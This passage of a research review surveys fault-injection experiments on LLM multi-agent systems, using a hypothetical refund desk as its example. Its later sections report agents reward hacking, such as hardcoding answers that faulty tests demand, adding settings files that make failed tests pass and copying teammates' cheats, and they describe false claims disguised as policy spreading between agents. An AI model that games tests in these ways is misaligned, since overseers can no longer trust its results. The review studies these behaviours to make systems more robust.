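These four experiments cover all 15 combinations of the four parts. For example, disabling the reviewer and the database together is unnecessary because losing the reviewer alone stops the refund.

Engineers at Netflix covered the opening screen in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which occurred only under a combination of faults. They could not repeat a customer's request with different faults, because the services kept changing and a repeat could alter stored data. Instead, they grouped requests that used the same services and treated each new request in a group as a repeat of the earlier ones.

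The team also had to decide what counted as success. Some services returned the standard code for "OK" even when the customer saw an error, so the team relied on reports from customers' devices. In a few experiments the fault also broke the reporting, so they treated a missing report as a failure. Similarly, an agent may say it has finished a refund when it hasn't, so its message alone shouldn't count as success.

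Later work has found limits to the shortcuts. *FastFI* (2026) reports that results for one service may not carry over to other requests that use it, because each calling program handles the failure differently. A language model can respond differently even to the same request. If its backup plan works 80% of the time, a single trial will probably succeed, and the search will wrongly record the backup as dependable. Ruling out a success rate of 80% or lower with 95% confidence would take 14 successes in a row.

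Agents can also take routes that nobody designed. If both the database and the stored copy are unavailable, the records agent might guess the total from the customer's message. The refund would go through, and the search would count the guess as an alternative route unless the testers also checked the amount.

### What has to change for agents

Netflix's steady state is the number of videos that start, and a viewer will soon notice if the wrong film plays. At the refund desk, the number of refunds per hour can look normal while every amount is wrong, so the steady state for agents should include correctness as well as speed and availability. The shop could use the card company's records, instead of the agents' own notes, to measure the share of finished cases in which the right customer received the right amount.

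Random variation makes this share harder to compare. Suppose an agent gets 2% of refunds wrong in normal operation and 6% wrong under a fault. A tester would need roughly 400 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the fault raised the error rate to 30%, about 30 cases in each group would be enough. Netflix's combination search recorded a bug only when more than 75% of the affected requests failed. That rule suits software that nearly always fails in the same way, but it would miss a fault that makes an agent get 30% of refunds wrong.

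Small changes in an agent's setup can also affect the result. Reid and colleagues recommend repeating each simulation from the same starting point, then rewording the instructions slightly without changing their meaning. If the result changes a lot, it may depend on details that the shop will soon change. They also say that any agent needs retesting after a software update, including a new model version.

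The greatest difference is that some actions are permanent. When a Netflix experiment goes wrong, the platform removes the fault and customers can press play again, but stopping a refund experiment doesn't bring back money or unsend an email. Even a 1% sample can do a lot of damage. In a shop with 10,000 refunds a day, it would include 100 of them, and a units error that turned each £45 into £4,500 could pay out £450,000. The blast radius of an agent test should be limited by money and the number of permanent actions, as well as by share of traffic. Early tests should use an imitation payments tool that records requests without paying them.

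If the test and comparison groups share memory, a false note from the test group could reach the comparison group, which would make the two look more alike and hide the harm. The note could also stay in memory after the experiment ends. Each group therefore needs its own copy of the memory, and testers need to restore the original afterwards.

Experiments on a model of the system avoid these dangers, but their results are only as accurate as the model. *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing* (2026) simulates faults, then injects separate faults into the real application to check predictions that the researchers fixed in advance. A similar check at the refund desk could start with faults that cannot move money, such as a slow database.

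### A research plan and a monthly routine

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) outlines a doctoral project due to finish in December 2028. Owotogbe plans to catalogue the ways multi-agent systems fail, build a framework for injecting those failures, and test it with the consulting firm Deloitte. The project would also examine whether such tests could support a certificate of robustness. The paper reports a literature review but no experiments on agents, although Owotogbe has since co-written a study of faults in agents' tools.

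AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises companies that already run agents to inject faults at least monthly, outside the live system. For each fault, the team should write down in advance which backup will take over, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. A failed test should block the release of new software. Every three months, staff should also practise responding to failures under time pressure.

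| | Owotogbe's plan | AWS's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Develop and evaluate a framework | Find weaknesses before each release |
| Faults it names | Agent failures, communication delays and breakdowns, hallucinations | Throttled services, failed machines, broken network links |
| Where tests run | Isolated environments first, then industrial case studies | Non-production environments |
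| What it measures | Errors, response time, fault detection, use of computing power, and users' experience | Whether backups take over, loss of function, recovery time |

AWS's criteria are easier to use now, but AWS names only infrastructure faults. A refund desk could pass all of those tests and still pay £4,500 instead of £45 when an order total arrives in pence. Owotogbe's plan includes hallucinations and communication failures, which are closer to that problem. Neither document specifies how many times to repeat a test to allow for random variation.

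AWS gives no data to support its monthly minimum, and it recommends its own commercial product for running the tests. Agents also don't necessarily change on a monthly schedule. Tests before each release catch the shop's own changes, but a model provider may update the model between releases. The shop would do better to test after every change it can detect and use the monthly run to check for changes it can't.

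### Does chaos engineering reduce outages?

There is good evidence that chaos engineering finds weaknesses. Besides the 11 critical failures in its opening screen, Netflix found backups that didn't work as intended and timeouts that were too long. In one experiment, engineers added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a single type of call. The waiting calls used up the program's capacity, and it began giving every user the backup response. Engineers could fix this by shortening the timeout.

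Such repairs would plausibly help because chaos experiments exercise error-handling code, which programmers rarely do in ordinary testing. Basiri and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures came from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors.

Neither of the Netflix reports on automated experiments measures whether the company had fewer outages afterwards. Fossati and colleagues reviewed 50 articles, 32 of them from vendors' websites, so much of the wider literature comes from people with something to sell. They also mention an analysis of historical data that identified cases where chaos engineering could benefit a business, but that is weaker evidence than a comparison of outage rates.

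A convincing comparison of outages with and without chaos engineering would be difficult because major outages are rare. Suppose a service has four a year and chaos engineering halves that number. A company would need about 11 years of records with the practice and 11 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A group of companies could get the same information in one year from about 22 similar services, if they chose at random which half would start chaos engineering first.

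## Fault-injection experiments on tools and messages

Researchers can run an agent on the same tasks hundreds of times, with and without a chosen fault, whereas comparing outage rates takes years. Each faulted run then has a matched clean run, identical except for the injected fault. At the refund desk, the fault could enter through a tool's reply to an agent or a message between agents.

### From bug reports to a fault profile

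Iannillo and colleagues wanted to inject tool faults in roughly the proportions in which people report them. In September 2025 they collected discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public projects that provide MCP tools, and kept 57,240 threads after filtering. GPT-4o sorted these by the type of failure and how long it lasted. Most threads did not describe a failure, so the final profile uses 13,824 of them.

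| Fault type | Example at the refund desk | Share of profile |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The database replies "access denied". | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | The reply has the right format, but about a third of its words or numbers are wrong. | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | The reply never comes. | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | The order total arrives as text where the agent expects a number. | 4.0% |
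| Delayed response | The reply comes 30 seconds late. | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | A few words or numbers have one wrong character. | 1.4% |

The faults in the profile also differ in persistence. A permanent fault affects every call until someone repairs it, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the profile, and transient faults less than 1%.

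These are shares of bug reports, which can differ greatly from the shares of failures in operation. Suppose a payments tool has one permanent failure and 1,000 brief ones in a year. If users report the permanent failure and only one of the brief ones, half the reports will describe permanent failures. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the profile as a stress test.

### The 1,350 runs

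The injection program, MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and its tools. It can delay, alter or block a reply without any change to either side. The experiment combined

25 tasks × 3 agent programs × 2 models × 3 conditions × 3 repetitions = 1,350 runs.

The models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI. The three agent programs were the widely used LangChain and OpenAI Agents SDK, and a planning loop from MCP-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks. The experiments compared runs with no injector, runs where the injector passed everything through unchanged, and runs where it injected faults from the profile. The first two conditions gave similar scores, so the injector itself had little effect.

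Another language model scored each result out of ten, with unfinished runs given zero. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23, yet at least 88% of runs finished for every combination of agent program and model. Among tasks that the agents finished both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57%. Monitoring only whether agents finished would have missed most of this decline.

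A high score did not always mean that the agent had coped with a fault. One agent converted units from memory without calling any tool, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for tool use. Plausible answers with so little support from tools were almost as common without faults (21 of 450 runs) as with them (27 of 450), so the faults did not cause most of them. At the refund desk, an agent that behaved this way might state an order total without looking it up.

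The faults were severe as well as persistent. MCP-Injector usually drew one fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to every tool. After 68% of failed calls, the planning loop tried a different tool. Switching could rarely help when all the tools had the same fault, though it would be sensible if only the customer database were down. The results also provide almost no evidence about temporary faults, which accounted for only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred.

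None of the three agent programs had a fixed rule for repeating failed tool calls, so retries were up to the model. In 38 runs, the model called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest streak was 12. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "Might be permission issue; perhaps we cannot get data. Could stop," but it kept trying until it ran out of turns.

The experiment did not show that the larger model tolerated faults better. On finished runs, the smaller model's average score fell from 8.13 to 3.26 with faults injected, and the larger model's fell from 8.37 to 3.68. But the larger model finished fewer of its faulted runs, 91.1% compared with 95.6%. A statistical model estimated almost no difference in the share of its fault-free score that each kept, with a 95% interval from 0.39 in the smaller model's favour to 0.37 in the larger model's favour. Since the average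 share kept was only about 0.4, the data are compatible with either a large benefit or a large disadvantage from size.

The choice of agent program may matter more. The planning loop lost 0.93 points more than LangChain, but the interval for that estimate almost reached zero. The loop also made more tool calls, so it was exposed to more faults, an average of 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain.

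### Temporary faults and believable errors

Agents do much better when a fault clears. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks such as booking flights and processing returns. In one set of runs, about 17.5% of tool calls failed:

| Injected fault | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial replies only | 78 |
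| A mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Retries explain the result for timeouts. If 17.5% of calls fail independently and the agent makes up to three attempts, all three fail only 0.175³ ≈ 0.5% of the time, whereas with a permanent fault they always fail. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the gap between the best and worst rows is only four runs. The tasks, models and scoring also differ from those of Iannillo and colleagues, so the persistence of the faults is unlikely to be the only reason the results differ.

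An earlier, smaller experiment showed that the type of fault matters too. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on five simple problems, such as splitting a restaurant bill. Each type of fault was tested in 45 runs, and the fault lasted for the whole run.

- When the tool was slow, every answer was correct.
- When the tool hung, 28 runs timed out. In the runs that succeeded, the agent had solved the problem without calling the tool.
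- When the tool returned obvious nonsense, seven runs ended in a wrong answer with no warning.
- When the tool returned a slightly wrong value, 24 did.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern with twelve types of fault in MCP replies. Averaged over five combinations of model and agent program, agents passed between 86% and 100% of tests when a tool failed to run properly, but between 42% and 52% when the fault was in the quality of the data.

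How the agent program reports an error also affects what the model does next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) kept the error text fixed and changed where it appeared in the conversation. When a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, five of six mid-sized open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. These models often failed to retry when they should have, unlike the agents in the MCP-Injector experiment, which often kept trying when they should have stopped.

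Woo and colleagues then restated the error in a new user message, with a sentence of advice such as "retry the same call". On a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones. The change produced no measurable gain on a second set of tasks that included silently corrupted data. Two teams could therefore inject the same fault and get different results because their agent programs present errors differently. The shop should test with the agent program it will use live.

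### Faults in messages between agents

A message fault can affect a second agent even when the first has done its work correctly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied such faults in teams built with AutoGen. They used 100 tasks from five areas, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, and three mid-sized models. They identified four points at which a message could go wrong:

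- **I1, the first assignment.** The customer's case goes to the first agent. The researchers did not inject faults here, because the team might never have started work.
- **I2, the request for action.** The orchestrator asks the records agent to look up an order.
- **I3, the observation.** The database's result comes back.
- **I4, the evidence handoff.** The records agent's summary goes to the agent that will check it or act on it.

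The main experiment used six faults: a lost request at I2, and lost, late, incomplete, altered or out-of-date evidence at I4. Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 reached their target, and the rest did not because their runs ended too early. The task failed in 80.2% of the runs with a fault.

Some of those tasks would have failed anyway. Zhou and colleagues therefore also calculated the clean-conditional loss, which counts only faulted runs whose matched clean run succeeded:

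clean-conditional loss = (faulted runs that failed although the clean run succeeded) / (all faulted runs whose clean run succeeded).

Suppose the refund desk handles 80 of 100 cases correctly without a fault, and 60 of those 80 correctly with the fault. The loss is 20/80 = 25%. The calculation leaves out the 20 cases that failed without the fault.

This measure can overstate a fault's effect when agents behave randomly. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every case, 20% of its successes will turn into failures on a second run even if the fault does nothing. A tester can estimate this baseline by comparing two clean runs. The baseline would matter little for a loss of 97% but could matter a lot for a loss of 25%.

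### Silent failures

A silent failure is a failed run in which no component raised an error when the fault occurred. About two-thirds of the failures (8,335) had complete records of error detection. Of these, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, but the rate depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault | Share of recorded failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence is missing | 76.2% |
| The evidence has altered content | 26.3% |
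| An old message replaces the new one | 10.0% |
| The request never arrives | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrives, or arrives too late | 0% |

The system can detect a missing message because the next agent has nothing to do, but an incomplete message can still look normal. If the records agent's summary lost its line about an earlier refund, the policy agent could approve a second one without any sign of trouble. The overall figure of 20.7% depends on how often the researchers used each fault, so it doesn't estimate how often failures are silent in live systems.

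Some of these failures ended with the right answer. In one run, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. This standard is reasonable for a shop that must justify its refunds, but it makes the failure rates higher than the rates of wrong answers.

Testing only the network would have missed much of this. In a separate set of 3,600 runs, the researchers disrupted lower layers of communication, for example by delaying or damaging data packets. In 36% of these runs, the agents' messages showed none of the symptoms the researchers were tracking. Damaged packets never led an agent to accept damaged content. To test for altered or incomplete messages, a team has to change the messages themselves.

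### Why one topology did so much better

Each task ran in three topologies. In the sequential topology, a planner instructed a worker, whose evidence went to a verifier and then to a final decision-maker. In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor both instructed the worker and judged its evidence. The flat topology matched the sequential one, except that the worker also sent its evidence directly to the decision-maker.

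Under faults, the flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential teams in 3.3% and the hierarchical teams in 3.2%. The clean-conditional loss was about 97% for the sequential and hierarchical teams and between 37% and 62% for the flat teams, depending on the model.

The extra branch explains the difference, and part of its advantage was built into the experiment. The branch carried a copy of the evidence taken before I4, so the decision-maker still had a good copy if a fault struck the main path there. When evidence was lost at I4, the flat teams' success rate was about 66 points higher. When the fault came earlier, at I2 or I3, it damaged the information both branches relied on, and the advantage was less than one point. Five of the six faults in the main experiment were at I4, so the average of 53.0% reflects conditions that suited the flat design.

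An agent could also recover lost information by fetching it again. In website administration tasks, the worker looked up tables repeatedly. The researchers examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs, all with the same model, in which a table was lost at I3. In 82 of them the worker later received another table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. When the evidence was lost at I4 instead, the worker had already finished its lookups, and every run failed.

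At the refund desk, a second path would help only if it did not share the first one's weakness. Two copies of a summary that both pass through one shared memory could be lost together. A direct path also has a risk that this experiment could not reveal, because the injector damaged messages but never the worker's own output. If the records agent itself writes "£4,500" by mistake, a path that bypasses the reviewer carries the error straight to the payments agent.

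The second path also changed the mix of remaining failures. Among runs with complete detection records, 94.6% of sequential runs failed, compared with 32.1% of flat runs. But silent failures occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs, so they made up less than a fifth of failures in sequential teams and more than half in flat teams. Adding a second path may therefore greatly reduce alarms but leave almost as many silent failures.

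Changing the model made much less difference than changing the topology, because even a better model can't use evidence that never reaches it. In a matched set of faulted runs, switching to a different model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat topology rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

### Resending, refetching and paying twice

The 3% success rates come from teams with very little protection. In a further 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two remedies. The first resent lost messages and ignored duplicates. The second checked whether the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetched it again if it was not. Of 106 failures without protection, the first remedy fixed 72 and the second fixed the other 34, with no overlap.

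Refetching worked only while an undamaged source remained. The researchers showed this by spreading the same corruption to more paths, with 18 runs for each combination:

| Where the evidence was corrupted | Sequential: successes without → with both remedies | Flat: successes without → with both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First handoff and refetched evidence | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
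| Every path | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The last row shows how much the flat teams depended on their undamaged copy, since they failed every time the fault reached that copy too.

Resending a payment may do harm, unlike resending a summary. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied actions that take effect just before a crash or an interruption hides the result. In 200 cases where the system retried an action after a crash, each of three simpler set-ups carried out the action twice in 117. The fullest set-up, which gave each action a fixed identifier and kept a lasting record of it, never carried out an action twice.

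When Xu turned off the step that checks the outside system after a crash, the system still produced no duplicates, but the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 relevant cases. So even with a case number on every request, the refund desk would have to check the payments server to see whether a payment had gone through before telling the customer anything.

This protection slowed the system down, with the fullest set-up handling about one-seventh as many actions as the simplest in the same time. Xu used stored model outputs and a small test database, so the experiment shows how the surrounding software behaves, not whether a model would choose to pay again.

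### Faulty instructions and model replies

Faults can also begin in an agent's instructions or reasoning. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs and redirecting messages.

| Area | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that cannot work; a missing requirement |
| Memory | Lost history; a context that is cut too short |
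| Reasoning | False or invented information |
| Tool use | The wrong tool; wrong values; the wrong format |
| Agents' roles | Conflicting roles; an order to trust another agent blindly |
| User's instructions | Contradictions; vague wording |
| Communication | Messages that return to their sender; floods of copies; messages to the wrong agents |

Jia and colleagues tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Their robustness score is the share of originally successful tasks that the system still completes, so it is roughly one minus the clean-conditional loss. MetaGPT, which writes code in a fixed sequence of steps, scored as low as 44% when it received an unworkable plan. Table-Critic, in which a judge can send answers back for correction, scored above 89%. They attribute the difference to the correction loop. That is plausible, but each system worked on a different kind of task, so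 the tasks may explain part of the gap.

Shared storage helped in one case, when the researchers removed important information from a message. MetaGPT scored above 90% because later agents could find the missing information in a common pool of messages. CAMEL, a pair of agents without such a pool, scored about 67%. The refund desk's shared memory could help in the same way, though it can also spread a false note.

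The most surprising result came from a test of blind trust, in which Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept another agent's answers without checking them, then inserted errors into those answers. The system scored 6% with GPT-5 and 71% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. They found that GPT-5 followed the bad instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the answers. GPT-5 did better against other faults. With false information in MetaGPT, for example, it scored 45% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 23%. A better model in the reviewer's role may therefore make a badly written instruction more dangerous, so testing should cover the instruction as well as the model.

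Fixed rules handled communication faults well. MetaGPT's software filters out duplicate and misdirected messages before any model reads them, and the system scored above 93% on these faults. MetaGPT was the only one of the three systems in which the researchers could inject communication faults.

AgentChaos injects faults one layer lower, in the replies that agents receive from their language models. Its developers tested its 65 configurations on five agent systems and four models. Server errors and timeouts did less harm than replies cut to 30% of their length, because the systems detected the errors and retried, whereas a truncated reply often looked valid and passed to the next step. When a fault affected every model call, even the sturdier systems collapsed.

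On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, MapCoder, which works as a pipeline, lost 46 to 49 percentage points with each of the four models. The other three systems lost 15 to 25 points, and their order changed from one model to another. The developers describe the systems' ranking by robustness as identical across all four models, but these figures show only that MapCoder was consistently the least robust.

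Truncated replies were also hard to diagnose afterwards. Automatic diagnosis identified them correctly only 4.3% of the time, and developers often blame such failures on the model's ability. *AgentChaosBench*, a set of 275 runs from five systems, could help test better methods. According to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), it covers ten types of fault and includes a matched clean run on the same input, and every trace of the injection is removed before diagnosis.

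### What the experiments leave out

In these experiments, the injector controlled when a tool would fail, and the agents' own calls did not make failure more likely. An agent that called a broken tool 12 times wasted only its own time and tokens. At a busy refund desk, the same calls would slow the database for every other case. No experiment of this design can produce a metastable failure, because retries don't add load that causes further failures.

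Some fault-injection tools list a cascade among their faults. Gupta defined a "CascadingFailure" fault but did not use the setting that contains it, and AgentChaos imitates a cascading failure with a delay followed by an error. In both cases, the tester supplies the cascade as an input. To find out whether the agents would cause one themselves, a tester would need to run many cases at once, with a tool that slows down as the agents call it more often.

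Most runs ended after one task. Iannillo and colleagues, for instance, allowed at most 50 minutes. The agents therefore could not save a false note and find it again days later, as agents in AI Village did. The tool from Seyedghorban and colleagues can inject faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, but they leave memory faults to future work.

**Loops between deployed systems.** The tools in these experiments did not adapt to the agents' behavior, but another company's systems might. Suppose the refund desk repeats several payments after a timeout. The card company's fraud monitor might treat the repeats as suspicious and block the shop's refunds. The agents would then get another error, which could prompt more retries. Each system could still pass its own fault-injection tests. A tester would find the loop only by connecting the refund desk to a realistic copy of the fraud monitor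 and letting the two react to each other.

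## Experiments on how errors and cheating spread between agents

False claims and tricks for getting bad work past a check can do wider damage than a lost or damaged message, which mainly harms the task it belongs to. Agents may repeat a false claim and build on it, and other agents can copy a trick. At the refund desk, for example, the orchestrator might rely on an outdated notice about the refund rules, or the policy agent might discover that the reviewer approves any request that gives "damaged in transit" as the reason.

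### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues, whose equations describe how a claim spreads in rounds, also tracked a single planted error through six agent frameworks. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They added it to the standing instructions of the first agent to handle the task, then recorded which agents relied on it. They did not count agents that mentioned the notice only to reject it.

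Each team had three or four agents, including a reviewer. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% had adopted it, with wide variation between runs. The team's layout mainly affected how fast the error spread. In chains it moved forward one role at a time, while LangGraph's supervisor had passed it to most of the team by the second message.

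The reviewers' failure is less surprising given that developers train models to follow their standing instructions, so models by default give a lot of weight to a notice placed there. A reviewer with no independent record of where the data was also had little way of knowing that the notice was out of date.

A second experiment shows that the effect of a false claim depends heavily on how it is presented. The researchers put a false claim into an ordinary message and checked whether it corrupted the team's final result. When they stated the claim plainly, it almost never did. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it corrupted the result in 46.7% of runs. When they disguised the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it usually corrupted the result, except in CrewAI. Testing agents only with plainly stated falsehoods could therefore make them seem much safer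 than they are.

### Where the error starts and when someone corrects it

In the two star-shaped frameworks, Xie and colleagues compared a notice given to the hub with the same notice given to a worker.

| Framework | Adoption when the hub has the notice | Adoption when a worker has it |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

The hub clearly matters, but the worker figures are oddly low. If they are shares of the team, as in the main experiment, a single agent relying on the notice in a team of four would already give 25%. An average below that means in many runs even the worker with the notice did not rely on it, perhaps because the hub never gave it a task where the notice was relevant. Testers should check that a worker passed an error on before they conclude that the hub stopped it.

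The researchers also corrected the error at different points in a run. The team had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of work based on the error by the second step, 2.9 by the fourth and 3.9 by the sixth. The researchers call the growing difficulty of correction "consensus inertia". However, this count measures how much work the team has to redo, so it would rise with any delay, even if late corrections always worked. To learn whether late corrections fail more often, a tester would compare how many final results are right after early and late corrections.

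At the refund desk, a correction before step 5 changes one figure, but a correction after step 10 has to undo a note in shared memory, a decision, a calculation and perhaps a payment.

### Tracking each claim to its origin

Xie and colleagues then built a program that sits between the agents and keeps a record of where each claim came from. It handles every message in the same way:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
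2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed.
3. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, it returns the message to the sender with the evidence and asks for a rewrite.
4. It treats the remaining claims according to its setting. The fast setting passes them on with a label saying that they are uncertain. The balanced setting checks those that come from influential agents, such as a hub. The strict setting checks them all.

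The researchers tested the program on three frameworks against plain and disguised false claims, and compared it with three other defences.

| Defence | Final result free of the error | Result also usable | Tokens per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
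| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| A guard that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The last two defences kept out the error mostly by preventing the team from finishing, so they do poorly on the table's count of usable results. A refund desk could likewise avoid paying £4,500 by mistake by rejecting every request, but it would also refuse the valid ones. For claim tracking, the strict setting used 2.7 times as many tokens as the fast setting but kept the error out of only five more results in a hundred.

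The program's ability to block messages was essential. When the researchers left detection on but removed blocking, only 3.1% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. That version also used almost five times as many tokens as the undefended system.

On LangGraph, the defence's fast setting kept out only 58.3% of claims disguised as company policy. The researchers also built the store of facts that the program used for its checks, and the attacker could not adapt to the defence. A company would need an equally reliable store of its own. If the refund desk's program had first confirmed a wrong total of £4,500, it would approve every repetition of that figure and send the true one back as a contradiction.

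### Cheating on a faulty test

Agents can also copy each other's methods. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments to study how it spreads, fixing the design, sample size and predictions of each before running it.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Their instructions prohibited code tailored to particular tests and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent made its code return the wrong answer that the test required. In teams, a shared record showed the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments,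 the record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read this sentence, while agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 when they did not.

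Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record held only honest work. Seeing a cheat may not account for the whole gap, because the teams produced these records themselves. A problem that makes cheating easy will lead to more cheats in the record and to more cheating by the agents that read it. Vaid controlled for this in a later experiment by deciding what each record contained.

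| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, and the first accepted cheat accounts for most of it.

A cheat in the record shows an agent a method that works, and its label suggests that the method is allowed. Both seem to make agents more likely to copy it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied the cheat after the reversal.

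In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated too. That percentage is hard to interpret on its own, because about a third of the agents in the first team experiment cheated without seeing another agent do so. The experiment does show that an accurate reviewer is not enough to stop agents from cheating. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help. The same choice arises at the refund desk, where requests that the reviewer rejected could stay in shared memory as examples.

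Cheating also carried over to new problems, but mostly within one conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting each refund case with a fresh conversation might remove much of this effect, unless shared memory brings it back.

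### Networks of 256 agents

To see how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The other 191 could choose whether to cheat.

On the first of two programming problems, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. Cheating reached more agents when the links were random (34%) than when an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another (26%), but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real.

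The planted cheater cannot have started all of the cheating. In the first of those rounds, about 21 of the 191 agents in each network (11%) cheated, but only six could see the planted cheater's code, so at least 15 must have begun cheating for some other reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. This suggests that an unfair test can lead agents to start cheating as well as reward them for it.

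On the second problem, however, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks was a cheat, even though the planted agent cheated throughout. The results show that cheating can spread widely among agents, but two problems are too few to show how often it would.

Warnings helped, especially before the system had approved a cheat. In the networks, cheating in the last round was 12% instead of 30% when honest agents posted warnings. In small teams with one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label. If a records agent notices that colleagues are using a false refund reason, it needs a way to warn them before the reviewer approves the first request.

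Some models may resist this kind of pressure entirely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 4%, but that is far below the other models' rates. Most of the evidence comes from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which accounts for about 80% of the study's 20,111 agents. That total counts an agent once for each round it took part in, and the number of separate agents is closer to 12,000. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often a first cheat would occur in ordinary use.

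### When honest work can pass

Every problem in those experiments had a faulty test, so honest agents could never get their work accepted. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used problems that agents could solve in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open-weight models until the models learned to trick the testing program, for example by adding a settings file that made failed tests appear as passes. They then gave code from these models to other agents as examples. A submission counted as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that the trick could not affect.

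The models ranked very differently here. With ten examples from the more contagious of the two source models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The two studies used different model versions, tricks and instructions, so neither supports a general ranking of the companies. With the same source and number of examples, GPT-5.5 cheated far more often, in 24.9% of cases, when its first attempt failed and it could revise its code after reading the error report.

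Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should grow from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent sees k examples of work that passed the tests, and a small share x of all passing work consists of cheats. The chance that one of the examples is a cheat is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent produces a working cheat after seeing exactly one, and u the chance that it passes when it has seen none. In the next generation, cheats make up about kxθ/u of the passing work, so their share changes by the factor

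R = kθ / u.

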